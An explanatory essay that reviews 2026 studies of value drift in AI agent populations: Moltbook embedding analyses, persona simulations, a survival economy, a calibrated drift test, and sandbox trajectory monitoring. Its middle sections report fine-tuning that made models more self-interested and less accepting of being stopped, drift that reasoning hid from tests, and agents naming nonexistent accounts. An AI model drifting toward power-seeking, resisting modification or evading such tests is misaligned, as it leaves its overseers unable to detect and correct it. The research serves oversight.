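Most agents in use today don't form a population with common files, so the best field evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) report in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that it has about 2.6 million registered agents. They used a language model to turn each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for posts with similar meaning. For every agent with at least ten posts, they compared the average embedding of its earlier half of posts with that of its later half.

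Most agents changed modestly, and agents that posted more changed less. The changes had no common direction, and an agent was as likely to move away from the platform's average content as toward it.

The researchers then looked for signs that agents influenced one another. They divided each agent's posts into successive groups of ten and checked whether each group resembled the most popular posts in the previous group more than the least popular ones. The groups did not, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the popularity scores at random. An agent's next 20 posts also did not become more like a post it had just commented on.

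In the terms used above, Moltbook looks like a population with a correlation close to zero. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of consensus to the absence of shared social memory, which fits the formula. When they posted questions about who the influential agents were, the replies often named accounts or posts that didn't exist.

The finding is weaker evidence about values, because embeddings mostly capture what a post is about. An agent could become more callous while continuing to post about the same subjects. The embeddings also have 384 dimensions, so a shared movement in one of them is easy to miss. If all agents moved together along one direction by as much as they moved at random along each, the typical similarity between an agent's change and the average change would be only about 0.05, where 1 means the same direction.

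Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, measured the platform as a whole at regular intervals instead of following individual agents. Each observation takes up to 250 posts from the last two hours, 250 that are three to eight hours old, and 250 that are 12 to 24 hours old. The software embeds the title and the first 300 characters of each. Two of its measures correspond to the mean and the spread:

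$$D_t = 1 - \cos\left(\bar e(t),\, \bar e(t^-)\right), \qquad \phi_t = \text{average similarity between two posts in the sample}$$

Here $\bar e(t)$ is the average embedding now and $\bar e(t^-)$ is the average at the previous observation. $D_t$ rises when the centre of the discussion moves and $\phi_t$ rises when the posts become more alike, though either can change without the other.

From April to the end of May 2026, much of the similarity between observations faded within several hours. A weaker similarity declined over longer gaps, and there was no strong weekly cycle. Kopteva also reports that several attractive patterns disappeared under controls such as shuffling the order of the observations.

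A measure like $D_t$ can understate slow drift. If the average embedding turned by one degree between observations, always in the same direction, $D_t$ would be about 0.00015 each time, but after 90 observations the average would be at right angles to its starting direction. Kopteva also compares observations further apart, which helps. The method can't show whether agents have changed or different agents have started posting. Kopteva cites another Moltbook study in which some communities became more alike partly because of which agents joined and which stayed.

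Controlled simulations can follow the same agents throughout. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, created 1,238 characters from real answers to the World Values Survey. They placed each character on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from survival (concern with security) to self-expression. The characters discussed subjects such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers in 3,895 conversations, about six each, and kept a summary of every conversation in memory. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Gemma 4 E4B each played all the characters, and a judge model rated the values the characters expressed.

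| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characters that expressed their assigned values at the start | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Characters whose values then drifted | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Traditional, survival-oriented characters as assigned | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Traditional, survival-oriented characters at the end | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Characters balanced on both scales as assigned | 19.8% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
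| Characters balanced on both scales at the end | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

Few characters drifted, yet the population's final mix of values was very different from the one the researchers had assigned. Most of the difference probably arose before any drift, since more than half the characters never took on their assigned values. Whether a population has drifted therefore depends on the starting point it is measured from. If the procurement office's instructions describe careful officials, but its instances were never careful, comparing them with their first week would show no drift.

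The drift figures may be somewhat low. The researchers compared each character's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, so a change in the last conversation would have had little effect on the figures. The judge also made the final decision about what a character valued, and Atif and colleagues treat the percentages as approximate. The characters' values came from a prompt, and a model might keep its own default values more or less firmly than assigned ones.

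*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses another simulation to show why the mix of values in a population matters. The researchers placed 25 GPT-4o agents in a small economy with three factories. Each agent had to consume resources every day or drop out, and agents could share, attack or exchange messages. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove particular values in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the agents, and measured how much of the population survived over time.

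When all the agents lacked benevolence, the population quickly collapsed. Survival changed abruptly once about a quarter of them lacked it. For agents that prized power, the abrupt change came at about three quarters. So the harm done by drifted instances need not grow in proportion to their number, and an average score could change steadily while the outcome changed suddenly. The steps of 25 percentage points are too coarse to locate these tipping points precisely, and because prompts set the agents' values, the experiment doesn't measure how often agents would drift to those values.

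*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that detectable drift in groups of agents appears after a median of 73 interactions and that the success rate on tasks falls from 87.3% to 50.6%. Both figures come from 847 simulated workflows, in which software modelled how systems built on GPT-4 and Claude might behave, and Rath describes the results as projected. Because they depend on the simulation's assumptions, they can't confirm that real agents drift at that rate, or that Rath's proposed remedies would cut drift by 81.5%. The index behind the figures also combines 12 measures, such as the length of replies and the order in which agents use tools, that have more to do with reliability than with aims.

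### Calibrating a test for one model

To tell whether a model's character has changed, an inspector needs to know how much her test results vary when the model stays the same. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) set out to measure this variation with two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't.

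The test has 30 questions on self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access than its task needs, and 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each appears in six wordings. A further 35 are harmful requests that the model should refuse. Another language model classifies the answers, and the score is the percentage that count as aligned.

Kaplan first had every version of the models answer every question twice. The two sets of answers should differ only by chance, and across the 40 versions the self-interest scores differed by 0.6 percentage points on average. The test wrongly detected a difference in 2 of the 40 cases, about what a 5% error rate would produce. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so asking more questions improves precision more than using a better judge would.

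This noise determines the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, that change ranged from about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on to about 11 for Llama, and for harmful requests it ranged from 11 to 23. Halving any of these takes four times as many questions. Kaplan estimates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each model to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. Different wordings of one question don't count as independent, for the same reason that 10,000 correlated instances don't.

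Kaplan then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical questions, replacing some of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The table shows how far Qwen's self-interest score fell compared with a copy trained only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
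| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A model trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged with reasoning on, but the same weights were 30 points worse with reasoning off. Reasoning capped at 256 tokens, a few sentences, hid about four fifths of the drift at that dose. The model didn't seem to be concealing bad intentions, because under 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. Meaningless filler in place of reasoning also hid some of the drift, though Kaplan is less certain of that result.

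An office that tested its instances only while they were thinking carefully could therefore miss a change that appears whenever they answer quickly. A population short of computing power would have a reason to shorten its instances' reasoning, which might expose the change in all of them at once.

Kaplan also put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the context of the original Qwen, with the answers written as its own. With reasoning on, the model's self-interest score stayed within a point of its score after 100 correct exchanges, though it ran out of tokens before answering 55 of 790 questions. Fine-tuning on entirely harmful answers lowered the score by 12 points. Few studies compare context and fine-tuning on the same test, and this result favours the view that context does less lasting damage. But the context held 100 examples against 6,000 in training, and Kaplan reports no test of the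 harmful context with reasoning off.

Readings of the model's activations detected the hidden drift. At 75% harmful answers, the reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%. However, training on correct advice also moved this reading, without making the model's behaviour less aligned, and the harmful content then moved it further by about half that amount. The readings are good for detecting that a model has changed but much worse for telling whether the change is bad.

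To isolate the effect of harmful content, Kaplan measures drift against the copy trained on correct answers. That copy of Llama refused 19 points fewer harmful requests than the original model did, and this loss doesn't appear in the drift scores. An inspector of a ruling population would care about the total change since release. She should also compare against a fixed old version. If the model moved a tenth of a point a day, a test that can detect 3 points would miss each day's change, but after about a month it would usually detect the total change from the original.

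### From snapshots to trajectories

Even a calibrated test describes a model only at the time of testing. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators of systems that keep learning should study whole trajectories, to learn both which behaviours a system could reach and which it is likely to reach on its present course.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running copies of the system through long, controlled series of interactions in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Evaluators would write some of the series, use simulated users who react to the system in others, and sometimes let the system choose its own next input. At intervals they would pause its learning and test its character. They could then train a monitor model on these records to predict from a system's present state how its character will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that Bigelow's formula for how the effects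 of examples add up already gives a similar prediction within one session.

There are two obstacles. The system might be chaotic, so that tiny differences grow. If a difference between two copies grew by 10% a session, it would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 sessions, and predictions that far ahead would be useless. The system might also have several attractors, states toward which different histories converge. Every copy in the sandbox could then settle into decent behaviour while an unusual sequence of events in the real world led to much worse behaviour. One example can show that either problem exists, but no number of good runs can prove that neither does.

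Developers could design systems to avoid both. In the earlier model of drift, a pull back of 5% per update brings two copies that receive the same updates closer together each time, so a difference of one unit shrinks to 0.006 after 100 updates. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend update rules with this property, along with limits on how much experience a system can accumulate and automatic pauses when its course becomes hard to predict. In the scenario, the population would have to choose to keep these limits on itself.

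When instances keep private notes, evaluators can run thousands of them separately and treat each as one trajectory. But if the instances share a memory, all reading and writing the same files, the population has a single joint history, and each sandbox run has to simulate the whole population. Finding a disastrous course that occurs in one history out of a thousand would then take about 3,000 simulated populations.

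### When instances have different weights

A population that trains separate branches of its model, perhaps one for each ministry, would have several sets of weights at once. Suppose there are $G$ equal branches, with a correlation $r_{\text{in}}$ between instances of the same branch and $r_{\text{out}}$ between instances of different branches. The variance of the population's mean becomes

$$s^2\left(r_{\text{out}} + \frac{r_{\text{in}} - r_{\text{out}}}{G} + \frac{1 - r_{\text{in}}}{N}\right)$$

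For 10,000 instances with $s = 1$ and a correlation of 0.9 within a branch, the spread of the mean is 0.95 if they all belong to one branch. With 100 independent branches, it falls to about 0.1. If those 100 branches have a correlation of even 0.1 with one another because they train on similar records, the spread is 0.33.

Atif's results hint that different models may not be very independent. Three models from two companies, each playing the characters separately, all shifted the population toward traditional, survival-oriented values, though by different amounts. The same judge rated all three, so part of the common shift could come from the judge rather than the models. A study of a mixed population would need to let different models talk to each other, record each one's starting values, and use several judges.

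Researchers using the Moltbook measures would need to know which weights each agent runs on. They could then calculate how much of the variation in drift lies between branches, as the $F_{ST}$ statistic does for cultures. Kopteva notes that nobody controls the composition, prompts or goals of that population, so a change in the platform's average could mean only that many owners had switched their agents' models.

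Tanaka's formula assumes that every agent learns at the same rate and has the same bias, and Tanaka leaves mixed populations to future work. If branches have different weights, their biases might cancel out, or one strongly biased branch might win over the rest, depending on which agents talk to each other.

The sandboxes in Pacchiardi's proposal would have to cover each branch, because a monitor trained on one branch might not predict how another behaves. The branches would also have to interact in the sandbox if they interact in reality, since two models that are stable alone could develop new behaviour together.

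Kaplan's test could be run on each branch separately, with reasoning on and off, using the original model as a common reference. The activation readings would be harder to share between branches, because even two copies trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. The judge would also need to stay fixed. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when it scores a model before and after a change, but this fails if the population uses its latest model as the judge and the judge drifts along with the models it scores. A population that keeps its old weights can easily keep a frozen judge.

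With a hundred branches, a test with a 5% error rate would flag about five unchanged branches on each run. The population would have to retest the flagged branches with new questions before restoring any old weights, or it would regularly throw away what healthy branches had learned.
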